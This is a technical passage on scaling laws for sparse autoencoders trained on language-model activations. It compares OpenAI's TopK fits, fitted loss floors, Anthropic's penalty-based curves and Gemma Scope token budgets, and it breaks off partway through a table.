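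Width sets the fraction of the remaining error that each active latent removes, and k sets the number of active latents. By this formula, each active latent removes 3.0% of the remaining error when the dictionary has 131,072 entries in 768 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary raises this to 3.2%. The difference compounds, so the larger dictionary's error is 5.6% lower than the original's with 32 active latents and 21% lower with 128.

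Real activations are not Gaussian, so the bound doesn't apply to them. The table compares the Gaussian exponents with OpenAI's. The figure of 10,000 dimensions is an illustrative guess at GPT-4's d_model.

| k | Gaussian data, d = 768 | Gaussian data, d = 10,000 | OpenAI's GPT-4 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.163 |
| 128 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.221 |
| 512 | 4.0 | 0.108 | 0.279 |

If GPT-4's activations have on the order of 10,000 dimensions, their reconstruction error falls far faster with width than the counting argument allows for Gaussian data. The extra entries must therefore do more than add random choices, presumably by matching directions that the language model uses.

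The exponent also depends on k differently. In the Gaussian case, it is nearly proportional to k when k is small, so doubling k roughly doubles it, whereas in OpenAI's fit, doubling k adds 0.029 to it. The bound is a good reason to expect steeper lines at larger k, but it doesn't support an exponent that is linear in ln k, and we can't use it to predict the size of γ.

### Is ln k the right form?

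Theories based on the structure of activations haven't supplied the missing form either. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as allocating latents among features. In the simplest version, each feature needs one latent, and the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)) for some constant a. An autoencoder with n latents learns the n most common features. The loss that more width could remove comes from the rarer features, and summing their frequencies gives a power law, n^(−a).

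In this theory the width exponent depends only on the data. The autoencoder is penalized for active latents but has no limit on their number, and the features don't compete with one another. Since k doesn't appear, the theory gives no reason for the lines to have different slopes. A limit might make the slopes differ, because extra width mostly adds latents for rare features, and these help only if they are among the k active latents on the tokens where their features occur. When k is small, latents for stronger and more common features may already fill those places. Michaud and colleagues don't work out this case, so this is a guess.

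The data from the machine learning embeddings rule out an exponent proportional to k, because k rises eightfold across the grid while the exponent rises by less than half. We can't tell from these data whether the exponent is linear in ln k or linear in k with a constant added, because the two predictions differ by less than the noise.

The AIC comparison by Zaher and colleagues, which covers L0 from 16 to 192, is a more direct test. The version with a squared ln k term in the interaction beat OpenAI's form at no more than one of the six layers. Their filter on the trend in the exponent could have favoured a simple form, but it dropped only 3 of 49 L0 values, so it probably had little effect on the result.

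Other curves would fit the same exponents almost as well. For example, an exponent proportional to k^0.195 matches OpenAI's values at k = 32 and k = 512. At k = 128 it gives 0.213, while OpenAI's equation gives 0.221, and distinguishing the two would require precise losses over a wide range of widths. The gap grows outside the fitted range. At k = 8, the power law gives 0.124 and OpenAI's equation gives 0.104, so ten times the width would cut the reducible loss by 25% under the power law and 21% under OpenAI's equation.

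## Deciding whether the loss has a floor

An unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation almost perfectly, even at k = 1. The encoder wouldn't prevent this, as Gao and colleagues note that, with their encoder initialization, an infinitely wide autoencoder would be optimal before any training. The floor in OpenAI's equation therefore can't hold at every width, since it implies that an autoencoder with 32 active latents will always miss about a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations. Yet adding a floor substantially improved the fit of both their laws, the one for width and the one for compute.

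### Limits and fitted constants

The fitted B is the constant that best accounts for how the loss curve bends over the widths in the fit. It equals the curve's limit, the loss approached as width grows forever, only if the curve keeps the same shape at every greater width. Results from a finite set of autoencoders can't establish that.

The true limit of zero doesn't help in planning a training run. For Gaussian data in 768 dimensions, the bound proved by Fletcher and colleagues implies that with one active latent, a normalised MSE of 0.1 would take more than 10^380 dictionary entries. Real activations fill their space much less evenly and would need fewer, but still far too many to train. The practical questions are why the curve bends at the widths people train, and how far beyond them a constant remains a good description.

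Three losses at the same k are enough to calculate a floor, provided each width is the same multiple of the one before:

B = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

For a pure power law, L₂² equals L₁L₃, so the formula gives zero. For a curve that levels off, it gives a positive number even if the curve's limit is zero.

### Noise-like parts of the activations

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain a spectrum of components with different amounts of structure. Extra latents reduce the error quickly on highly structured components and slowly on less structured ones. Pure noise would be the extreme case, since it has no structure for a dictionary to learn.

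To test how the loss scales on noise, autoencoders with k = 32 were trained on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The loss fell with a width exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. Doubling the width therefore cuts the loss by about 2.7% on noise and 16.5% on the activations.

Noise doesn't create a true floor, because an exponent of 0.04 is small but isn't zero, but its effect can look very much like one. Suppose the loss at the narrowest width is 0.5, made up of a part of 0.3 that falls with an exponent of 0.26 and a part of 0.2 that falls with an exponent of 0.04. The last column of the table shows the values of a power law plus a floor that passes through the first three totals.

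| Width, relative to start | Structured part | Noise-like part | Total loss | Fit with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.184 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 64 | 0.102 | 0.169 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.143 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.131 |

The fit has a floor of 0.128 and an exponent of 0.23. Over the first 64-fold increase in width, it differs from the true curve by less than 0.1%, which is well below the variation between random seeds. The true loss drops below the fitted floor only when the dictionary is about 500,000 times its starting width, or more than 8 billion latents for a series that begins at 16,384.

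In the model comparison by Zaher and colleagues, AIC favoured a floor over a sum of two power laws at most of their layers, but when the two curves are this close, AIC tends to favour whichever has fewer parameters.

The Gaussian experiment shows how noise would change the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain any. Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand where the floor comes from. For noise to explain the whole floor, it would have to make up roughly a fifth of the variance.

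### Error that a linear map cannot predict

Another approach is to study the autoencoders' reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) collected about 247,000 activations and computed the error vector x − x̂ for many published autoencoders. They used linear regression to predict each error vector from the activation x. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

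The reason for the split is that if an autoencoder merely lacks latents for some features, and those features point in nearly perpendicular directions, the missing piece is close to a fixed projection of x, which a regression can recover. Widening the dictionary should then shrink the linear error as the autoencoder learns those features.

The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, with lower values for wider dictionaries and higher L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error was a roughly constant share of the activations' variance across widths at a given L0. Nearly all the benefit of extra width came from reducing the linear error. This makes the nonlinear error an obvious candidate for the floor.

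Nonlinear error also seems to be slightly harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues took an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each kind of error. The new autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. The latents trained on nonlinear error also scored slightly lower, by about five percentage points, on an automated test of interpretability.

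Replacing the encoder with an iterative search for better active latents, using the same dictionary and the same number of them, reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The one-pass encoder is therefore probably not the main cause of the bend.

Several observations count against equating nonlinear error with the floor:

- At four other layers, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as width increased, although there were too few autoencoders to be sure.
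- At layer 20 of the 9B model, the fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear error. If both trends continued, some linear error would remain at any width, so the floor would contain both kinds.
- The widths at that layer span a factor of 64. A power law with an exponent of 0.04 would fall by only 15% over that range, which could easily pass for "roughly constant".

Nonlinear error depends on the autoencoder as well as the activations, because it is defined as whatever remains of x after subtracting the reconstruction and the regression's prediction. The reconstruction alone predicts half of the variance in the nonlinear error, though Engels and colleagues warn that this is partly true by construction. A constant nonlinear error could therefore reflect a limitation shared by autoencoders of this design, rather than a part of the activations that no dictionary can capture.

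### Curved features that absorb latents

Some features may need more than one direction. For example, a language model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A feature whose values form a curve or surface is called a *feature manifold*. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the autoencoders divided the circle into arcs, with one or a few latents for each. Adding latents made the arcs narrower and lowered the loss slightly, and the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. Those latents would otherwise have been available for rarer features.

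Their allocation model works out the consequences. It assumes that every latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the expected loss is a sum over features. Write pᵢ for the frequency of the i-th most common feature and mᵢ for the number of latents assigned to it. Suppose that frequencies fall as i^(−(1+a)), and that the loss on each feature falls as mᵢ^(−b). (The paper calls these exponents α and β.) Training then has to minimise

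p₁m₁^(−b) + p₂m₂^(−b) + …, subject to m₁ + m₂ + … = n

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so pᵢmᵢ^(−b−1) must be the same for every feature. Solving for mᵢ gives

mᵢ ∝ i^(−g), where g = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

Features whose share is less than one latent get none, so the autoencoder never learns them. The outcome depends on whether g is above or below 1.

If a is smaller than b, g is below 1 and the shares shrink slowly with rank. Most latents go to the many rare features, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^(−a). This matches the simple version of the model, in which each feature needs only one latent.

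If b is smaller than a, g is above 1, and the shares shrink so quickly that nearly all the latents go to the most common features. The number of discovered features then grows only as n^(1/g), and the loss falls as n^(−b).

| Effect of ten times the width, with a = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered features | 10 times as many | 5 times as many |
| Loss at large widths | falls by 68% | falls by 11% |

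A single curved feature can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In a simulation where the most common feature had a small b and each of the others needed one latent, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

The slow regime described by Michaud and colleagues would produce something that looks like a fitted floor, although they focus on wasted latents and don't discuss floors. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the loss from discovered features falls with an exponent of 0.05, while the loss from undiscovered features falls with an exponent of 0.35. The total is the sum of a slow and a fast power law, as in the noise example.

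The value b = 0.05 comes from their experiments on hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions. These spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. But every point on them is the same distance from the centre, whereas real features vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, enough for one in each direction along each axis. Curved features that vary in strength like this would not absorb many latents, so they couldn't explain a slow decline in the loss.

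Published autoencoders show little sign of crowding either. If thousands of latents shared one surface, many would point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. In autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at most about 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one autoencoder the researchers examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead.

Estimates of a are even less reliable. In a few Gemma Scope autoencoders, latent frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74, which the paper interprets as an a of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, frequencies in the model fall with an exponent of 1 + a, so the same measurements would imply that a is negative. The paper leaves open which regime real autoencoders are in, and these measurements don't settle the question.

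The loss in these curves includes a sparsity penalty. Even when one latent reconstructs a feature perfectly, the penalty still adds to the loss whenever the feature is present. Any loss with such a penalty therefore has a real floor, but that floor doesn't show whether reconstruction error has one too.

### An experiment on 150 synthetic surfaces

In a language model, layers with more strongly curved activations also tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the activations lie. Zaher and colleagues used artificial data to vary the two independently. They made 150 surfaces by placing flat patches with 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. They left 13 flat and bent each of the others with 256 random waves, whose height controlled the curvature.

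On each surface they trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096. They then measured how well dimension and curvature predicted the width exponent, estimated without a floor, and the error at 4,096 latents. The table shows R², the share of variation explained, for the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions.

| Predicted quantity | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
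|---|---|---|---|
| Width exponent | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension mainly sets how fast the error falls, and curvature mainly sets how much error remains at the largest width. On the flat surfaces, the error fell below 0.00002.

The regressions leave out surfaces with six or fewer dimensions because 32 active latents can handle their curvature. Close to any point, a smooth surface of dimension d looks like a flat plane plus a slight bend. The plane needs d directions. The bend depends on products of pairs of coordinates, of which there are d(d + 1)/2, and each product may push the surface in a new direction. A flat space with

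d + d(d + 1)/2

dimensions is therefore enough to contain both the plane and the bend. The total is 27 for d = 6 and 35 for d = 7. With k = 32, the active latents can span the whole space in the first case but not in the second.

At the six Gemma 2 layers with fitted floors, the intrinsic dimension is about 15 to 26, so the threshold is between 135 and 377 active latents. If GPT-4's activations were similar, the effect of curvature should largely disappear by k = 512, but OpenAI's fitted floor is still 0.157 there. Either GPT-4's activations have a higher intrinsic dimension, or something besides curvature keeps the loss from falling further.

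Zaher and colleagues call the error at 4,096 latents a proxy for the floor rather than a limit, because the dictionary is finite and only 32 times as wide as the space. Elsewhere they go further and argue that when k is below the threshold, some error remains even with infinitely many latents. That can't be true of the best possible dictionary, which could have a latent in the exact direction of every activation.

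A rough calculation suggests that their main result doesn't need a floor at all. Suppose the autoencoder covers the surface with flat patches. As n grows, the radius of each patch shrinks as n^(−1/d). The gap between patch and surface is proportional to the curvature times the radius squared, so the squared error is proportional to

curvature² × n^(−4/d)

As in the experiment, the exponent depends on dimension and the height depends on curvature, but the error still goes to zero. Trained autoencoders probably fall short of this ideal. Even so, one would expect curvature to be related to the error at the largest width even for surfaces where the error has no floor.

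### How leaving out the floor biases the exponent

Whatever causes the bend, ignoring it changes the exponent. Write R₁ and R₂ for the reducible losses at widths n₁ and n₂, with the same k. Each total loss is R + B, or R(1 + B/R). Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals gives

ln(L₁/L₂) = ln(R₁/R₂) + ln(1 + B/R₁) − ln(1 + B/R₂)

The first term on the right equals α ln(n₂/n₁), by the definition of the width exponent. Dividing everything by ln(n₂/n₁) gives the relation already used to show how a floor mutes the interaction between width and k. Leaving out the floor lowers the exponent by

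ln[(1 + B/R₂) / (1 + B/R₁)] / ln(n₂/n₁)

Since R₂ is smaller than R₁, this correction is positive whenever the floor is.

OpenAI's coefficients at k = 50 show how large the effect can be. The true exponent is 0.181 and the floor is 0.1916. The reducible loss is 0.2887 at 16,384 latents and 0.1980 at 131,072, so B/R₁ is 0.663 and B/R₂ is 0.967. The correction is

ln(1.967/1.663) / ln 8 = 0.1678 / 2.079 = 0.081

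which leaves an apparent exponent of 0.10, little more than half the true value. Nothing about the two losses, 0.480 and 0.390, would alert a researcher to the problem. The two descriptions diverge only at larger widths:

| Extrapolation at k = 50 | With floor | Without floor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 1,048,576 latents | 0.327 | 0.316 |
| Loss at 16,777,216 latents | 0.274 | 0.239 |
| Width needed for a loss of 0.25 | 110 million | 11 million |
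| Width needed for a loss of 0.19 | impossible | 165 million |

At eight times the largest width in the fit, the predictions differ by less than 4%. But someone planning to reach a loss of 0.25 would get answers that differ by a factor of ten.

A floor that is too high makes the exponent too steep, so adding one isn't automatically the cautious choice. An exponent fitted without a floor describes the average slope of the total loss between two widths, while one fitted with a floor describes only the part of the loss above the fitted constant, so the two shouldn't appear in the same column of a comparison.

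### Two floors from the same laboratory

OpenAI's own results show how loosely data can pin down a floor. Their law for the best loss at a given compute budget is

L = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the training compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. Its floor is 0.09. The floor in the joint law runs from 0.199 at k = 32 to 0.157 at k = 512.

With unlimited compute, a researcher could train any width to convergence, so the two laws should approach the same value at the same k. Gao and colleagues don't state which k they used for the compute fit, but no sensible choice would reconcile the floors. The joint law's floor reaches the compute law's 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000. At least one floor must therefore be wrong as a limit, by a factor of nearly two or more.

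Both can still fit the data they come from. The loss predicted by the compute law falls from 0.41 to 0.24 over the chart's labelled range, which runs from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. These values are so far above 0.09 that a moderate change in the floor, offset by a change in the exponent, would barely affect the fit. The smallest autoencoders also fell off the trend, so the apparent bend could depend on whether they are included.

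The compute fit gives a lower floor than the joint fit, as we would expect if the apparent floor came from a slow power law. In the noise example, fitting widths 1, 8 and 64 gives a floor of 0.128, but fitting widths 64, 512 and 4,096 gives 0.104, whereas a real constant would stay the same. OpenAI's compute chart also covers larger widths than the joint chart, with autoencoders of millions of latents, while the joint chart stops short of 1 million. However, the two sets of autoencoders also differ in how long they trained, so the lower floor is only a hint of a slow power law.

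Random variation adds to the uncertainty. Adding seed noise of 0.5% to each of OpenAI's predicted losses at k = 50 for widths of 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 gives the floor calculated from them a standard deviation of about 0.034. A researcher could easily get 0.14 or 0.24 when the equation that generated the data has a floor of 0.19. Fitting several values of k together narrows the range, provided the assumed relation between the floor and k is right.

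### When to include a floor

The first requirement is a bend that is larger than the noise. For three evenly spaced widths on a logarithmic scale, a simple measure is

ln L₁ − 2 ln L₂ + ln L₃

which is zero for a straight line and positive for a curve that levels off. With seed noise of 0.5%, its standard deviation is √6 × 0.005, or 0.012. OpenAI's equation at k = 50 gives 0.035 for the three widths above, nearly three standard deviations. For 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents it gives only 0.004, so the bend would be invisible even after averaging over five values of k.

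A reasonable rule is to include a floor if the bend exceeds twice its standard deviation and remains after excluding autoencoders that are undertrained or have many dead latents, and if the floor improves the prediction for the widest dictionary when that dictionary is left out of the fit. The rule requires at least four widths at each k, because three determine the curve exactly. If the data fail any of these tests, it is better to report the no-floor exponent and the range of widths it applies to.

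When there are enough widths, it also helps to drop the narrowest and refit. If the fitted floor falls by more than the noise can explain, a second, slower power law describes the remaining loss better than a constant does, even if there isn't enough data to estimate its exponent.

To use a fitted floor, other people need to know k, the range of widths, the definition of normalised MSE, and the range of floors that fit almost equally well. The report should also give the lowest measured loss, since the floor can't be higher than that apart from noise. For dictionaries wider than any in the fit, it should give predictions from the fits with and without a floor. Others can check a claim such as "a fitted floor of 0.19 at k = 50, for widths from 16,384 to 1 million". The report shouldn't call this "an irreducible loss of 0.19", because that would also be a claim about dictionaries that nobody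 has trained.

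## Comparing Anthropic's curves, which fix a penalty and not k

Anthropic's scaling curves are two months older than OpenAI's and come from a different experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, a note in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team studied how best to use a given amount of compute to train an autoencoder. They used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and did not fix the number of active latents. They tracked the full training loss, which is the squared error plus the L1 term, with λ = 5.

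Anthropic's team trained autoencoders on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They varied the width and the number of training steps, and kept the learning rate and batch size constant. Compute is roughly proportional to width times steps, and for each compute budget they looked for the combination with the lowest loss. Results were qualitatively similar with other penalty strengths and with a loss that used L0 in place of the L1 term, but the team warns that losses with different penalty strengths aren't comparable.

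In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, again with λ = 5. They report three trends:

- With the best choice of width and steps, the loss falls approximately as a power law in compute.
- The best width and the best number of steps both grow as power laws in compute, and the width grows somewhat faster.
- The best learning rate falls approximately as a power law in compute.

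The text doesn't give exponents for any of these trends or the range of widths and steps in the sweep. The first two trends appear as plots, but Anthropic left the units off some of the paper's plots because the model is proprietary. The edition that Templeton and colleagues posted in May 2026 has the same text on scaling. So there are no Anthropic coefficients to compare with OpenAI's six.

If compute is width times steps, the exponents for the best width and the best number of steps must add up to 1. Since the best width grows somewhat faster than the best number of steps, its exponent is a little above one half. If it is 0.55, ten times the width goes with 66 times the compute and 6.6 times the steps. A point further along Anthropic's curve therefore has had more training as well as more latents, and none of the points has necessarily converged. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's paper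 is its compute law, where Gao and colleagues followed the Anthropic note but measured only reconstruction error.

### Three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet

The published numbers are for the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained after the sweep. The last column is the width multiplied by the share of latents that are not dead.

| Width | Average L0 | Variance explained | Dead latents | Live latents |
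|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | below 300 | at least 65% | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | below 300 | at least 65% | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | below 300 | at least 65% | about 65% | 11.7 million |

We can't fit a line to the three widths, which span a factor of 32, because the paper gives only one bound on L0 and one on variance explained for all three autoencoders. Their normalised MSE is therefore at most 0.35, and L0 could be 100 in one and 290 in another. If their errors depended on L0 as OpenAI's equation predicts at 131,072 latents, that difference in L0 alone would change the loss by about 16%.

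The number of training steps also complicates the comparison. Templeton and colleagues chose it to minimise their largest autoencoder's loss at a fixed compute budget, so 34 million latents could probably reach a lower error. The dead latents seem to be a result of scale, since Anthropic's April update reported fewer than 1% with a similar recipe on smaller models, at widths up to a few million.

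### The slope along a fixed-penalty path

Even a complete set of errors at λ = 5 wouldn't be a slice of OpenAI's surface, because L0 can change with width. Take a single latent whose direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and let a be the activation that would reconstruct the input best. Training chooses the activation f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf

which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 5, a latent stays off unless it has at least 2.5 to contribute. (Anthropic scales activations so that their average squared length equals d_model.) Widening the dictionary could move L0 either way. New latents for rare features raise it whenever they clear the threshold, while one specific latent that replaces two general ones lowers it.

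Write k(n) for the L0 that results at width n when λ is fixed. The error then depends on n twice, directly and through k, and the chain rule gives

d ln L / d ln n = ∂ln L / ∂ln n + (∂ln L / ∂ln k) × (d ln k / d ln n)

The first term on the right is the slope at constant k, which a joint law describes. The second is the effect of L0 on the error, multiplied by the rate at which L0 changes. Anyone who reads the left side as a width exponent attributes both terms to dictionary width.

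For a hypothetical example using OpenAI's equation, suppose that a penalty gives L0 = 128 at 16,384 latents, where the predicted loss is 0.428, and that L0 then drifts as a small power of the width.

| Drift in L0 | L0 at 131,072 latents | Loss at 131,072 latents | Apparent width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 128 | 0.336 | 0.117 |
| k ∝ n^0.1 | 158 | 0.325 | 0.133 |
| k ∝ n^(−0.1) | 104 | 0.347 | 0.101 |

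The error falls with L0 at a slope of about −0.155 in this range, so a drift of 0.1 changes the exponent by 0.0155, which is tolerable. But that slope comes from TopK autoencoders, and Anthropic's data suggest a much steeper one for autoencoders with an L1 penalty. The April update lists results for three penalties (λ = 2, 5 and 10), all with 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The slopes in the last two columns are calculated from the other numbers.

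| Activations | L0 at λ = 2, 5, 10 | Normalised MSE at λ = 2, 5, 10 | Slope, λ = 2 to 5 | Slope, λ = 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100, 39, 20 | 0.031, 0.066, 0.131 | −0.82 | −1.04 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264, 70, 26 | 0.068, 0.125, 0.185 | −0.46 | −0.40 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82, 33, 9 | 0.095, 0.163, 0.255 | −0.60 | −0.33 |

Shrinkage, which adds to the error as the penalty gets stronger, probably explains part of the difference. The models are also far smaller than GPT-4, which may matter just as much.

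With a slope of −0.60, a drift of 0.1 would move the width exponent by 0.06, about half of the 0.117 in the example. If L0 fell by a third while the width grew eightfold, the error would hardly change, and a researcher would conclude that the extra latents had not helped.

L0 can change by that much for reasons unrelated to reconstruction quality. Anthropic mentions cases in which halving the width and doubling the training time changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. On the residual-stream slopes, a 30% lower L0 would raise the error by 13% to 24%. Presumably the lost latents were only faintly active, so they counted fully towards L0 but contributed little to the reconstruction. The two runs in each case also used about the same compute, so neighbouring points on a compute curve could differ this much in L0.

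### The penalty's share of the loss

Anthropic's scaling curves don't show the squared error alone, and the L1 term changes the slope in a different way. Write E for the squared error per token, S for the sum of the activations, and J = E + λS for the total. If training finds the best balance between E and S at each width, a small shift in that balance leaves J unchanged. Only the direct effect of width on E remains, so

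d ln J / d ln n = (E / J) × (∂ln E / ∂ln n, at constant S)

This removes the drift term, at least to first order, but it describes the effect of width at a constant sum of activations rather than at a constant number of active latents. It also multiplies the slope by the error's share of the total loss.

The April table allows a rough estimate of that share for the four-layer model's residual stream. Each autoencoder should have the lowest total loss at its own λ, so from λ = 5 to λ = 10 the squared error must rise by between 5 and 10 times the fall in S. S falls by 6.58, so the squared error rises by between 33 and 66. The normalised MSE rises by 0.0916. If its denominator is the average squared length of the activations, that average must be between about 360 and 720. At λ = 5 the squared error is then between 59 and 117, while the penalty is 5 × 19.1, or 96.

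Reconstruction error makes up between 38% and 55% of the loss. If the error alone had a width exponent of 0.12 at constant S, the total loss would have an exponent of only 0.05 to 0.07. Comparing that exponent directly with one from OpenAI's paper would make the dictionary appear to scale about half as well as it does. No constant factor can correct for this, because the error's share of the loss changes along the curve unless E and S fall at the same rate.

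### Putting the curves on common axes

To compare a penalty-based family with a TopK family, a researcher needs to train several autoencoders at each width with different penalties, and record each one's L0 and its reconstruction error without the penalty. The researcher can then use the measured L0 as k or interpolate to a common L0.

The penalties have to be closer together than Anthropic's three. For the residual stream of the four-layer model, a straight line on logarithmic axes between the results for λ = 2 and λ = 5 gives an error of 0.128 at L0 = 50, while a parabola through all three points gives 0.131. The gap is a little over 2%, several times the seed noise of 0.5% assumed in earlier examples. A discrepancy of that size at one end of an eightfold range of widths would move the exponent by about 0.01. If the curve bent the same way at every width, much of the discrepancy would cancel,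 but the penalties that bracket L0 = 50 at one width may not bracket it at another. Doing two extra runs near the target L0 is easier than working out which interpolation is right.

The effect of a penalty λ depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing every activation vector by √d_model divides the squared error by d_model but the L1 term only by √d_model, so λ = 5 has to become 5/√d_model to keep the same trade-off. For a model with 512 dimensions, λ = 5 on Anthropic's scale is about 0.22 on unit-length vectors like OpenAI's. Matching λ between two papers therefore isn't a substitute for matching L0.

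The training rule has to match too. A compute-optimal family and a converged family would give different exponents even at the same L0, as the Llama data on token budgets showed.

### How far the architecture moves the curve

Even after all this, the curves for ReLU and TopK autoencoders wouldn't coincide. At 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated autoencoders, which avoid shrinkage by choosing the active latents separately from estimating how active they are. They also found that at L0 = 128, the gap between TopK and ReLU grew as the autoencoders got wider, so architecture affects the width exponent as well as the height of the curve. They plot the lines but don't give their exponents, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

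The ReLU baselines look reasonably strong. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried five penalties and four learning rates, and trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. These baselines had no more dead latents than the TopK autoencoders, so dead latents are unlikely to explain the flatter curve. Shrinkage explains some of the difference in error. When they re-optimised the values of the active latents, the ReLU autoencoders improved more than the TopK ones, but this closed only part of the gap. The rest must come from the dictionary or from which latents the encoder selects.

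A ReLU autoencoder can also reach a given L0 in more than one way, with different reconstruction errors. Gao and colleagues report that it is sometimes better to train with a weak penalty and keep only the largest activations at test time than to train with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. This would fit with the faintly active latents in Anthropic's runs, since discarding them lowers L0 with little increase in reconstruction error. A paper that compares ReLU with TopK at L0 = 128 should explain how the ReLU autoencoder reached that L0.

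Anthropic checked OpenAI's result within weeks and reported in its June 2024 update that TopK and Gated autoencoders both had a clearly better trade-off between L0 and squared error than its standard L1 design. The two new designs performed about equally well. The result is more convincing because the team had spent less effort tuning them and hadn't added OpenAI's extra loss for dead latents. The update shows the result only as a plot, without printed error values, and the plot concerns the trade-off with L0, so it supports OpenAI's finding about the height of the curves but not the one about their slopes.

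The same update does print how often the latents are active:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The Gated and standard autoencoders have nearly the same L0, but activity is spread across their latents quite differently. L0 is the sum of all the latents' activation frequencies. In the standard autoencoder, the 13 most frequent latents can contribute at most 13 to that sum, and the next 347 at most 3.5. On an average token, at least 21 of its 38 active latents must therefore be ones that are each active on less than 0.1% of tokens, and there must be more than 21,000 of those. Matching L0 makes two curves comparable only in the average number of active latents per token.

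### Anthropic's later penalty on the number of latents

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a newer recipe, from January of that year. It uses JumpReLU and replaces the L1 term with

λ × (tanh(4f₁) + tanh(4f₂) + … + tanh(4fₙ))

where each f is a latent's activation and each dictionary direction has length 1. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a latent with an activation of 0.5 already pays 96% of the maximum. This is close to a fixed price per active latent. A second, much smaller penalty acts on latents that stay off, to keep them from dying, and the initial settings make about 10,000 latents active on each input at the start of training. The team still chose the number of steps and the learning rate from scaling laws, but the note contains no new fit.

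A fixed penalty per active latent still doesn't fix k, though L0 might drift less. Ideally, training would add active latents until the next one reduced the error by less than its penalty. If OpenAI's equation gave the error, and the penalty stayed constant while the width rose from 16,384 to 131,072, an L0 of 32 would rise to about 35, an L0 of 128 would barely change, and an L0 of 512 would fall to about 480. These changes are small because two effects nearly cancel. A wider dictionary leaves less error for extra active latents to remove, but each one removes a larger share of it because of the interaction term.

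That calculation applies a TopK law to a different architecture and assumes ideal training. Anthropic raises λ steadily from zero throughout training, so the final L0 could also depend on the number of steps. Measuring L0 at every width is easy and would show whether the drift is small enough to ignore.

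## Comparing the Gemma Scope suite with OpenAI's law

Anthropic described its scaling trends without publishing the coefficients. Google DeepMind released the trained Gemma Scope autoencoders but fitted no joint law to them. Zaher and colleagues have since fitted a joint law at every layer of two language models. They report that, at the same relative depth as OpenAI's GPT-4 layer, the width exponent is within about 0.03 of OpenAI's. The two exponents no longer agree when both come from the same kind of fit.

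### The autoencoders and their token budgets

Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The release has more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting the different sparsity levels. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The scaling fits use only the residual-stream autoencoders, listed here with layers numbered from 0. The last two columns are based on OpenAI's finding that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as n^0.65, and on the assumption that 4 billion tokens are enough for the narrowest dictionary.

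| Width | Layers in 2B | Layers in 9B | Training tokens | Tokens needed under OpenAI's rule | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | all 26 | all 42 | 4 billion | 4 billion (assumed) | 100% |
| 32,768 | 12 | 20 | 8 billion | 6.3 billion | 127% |
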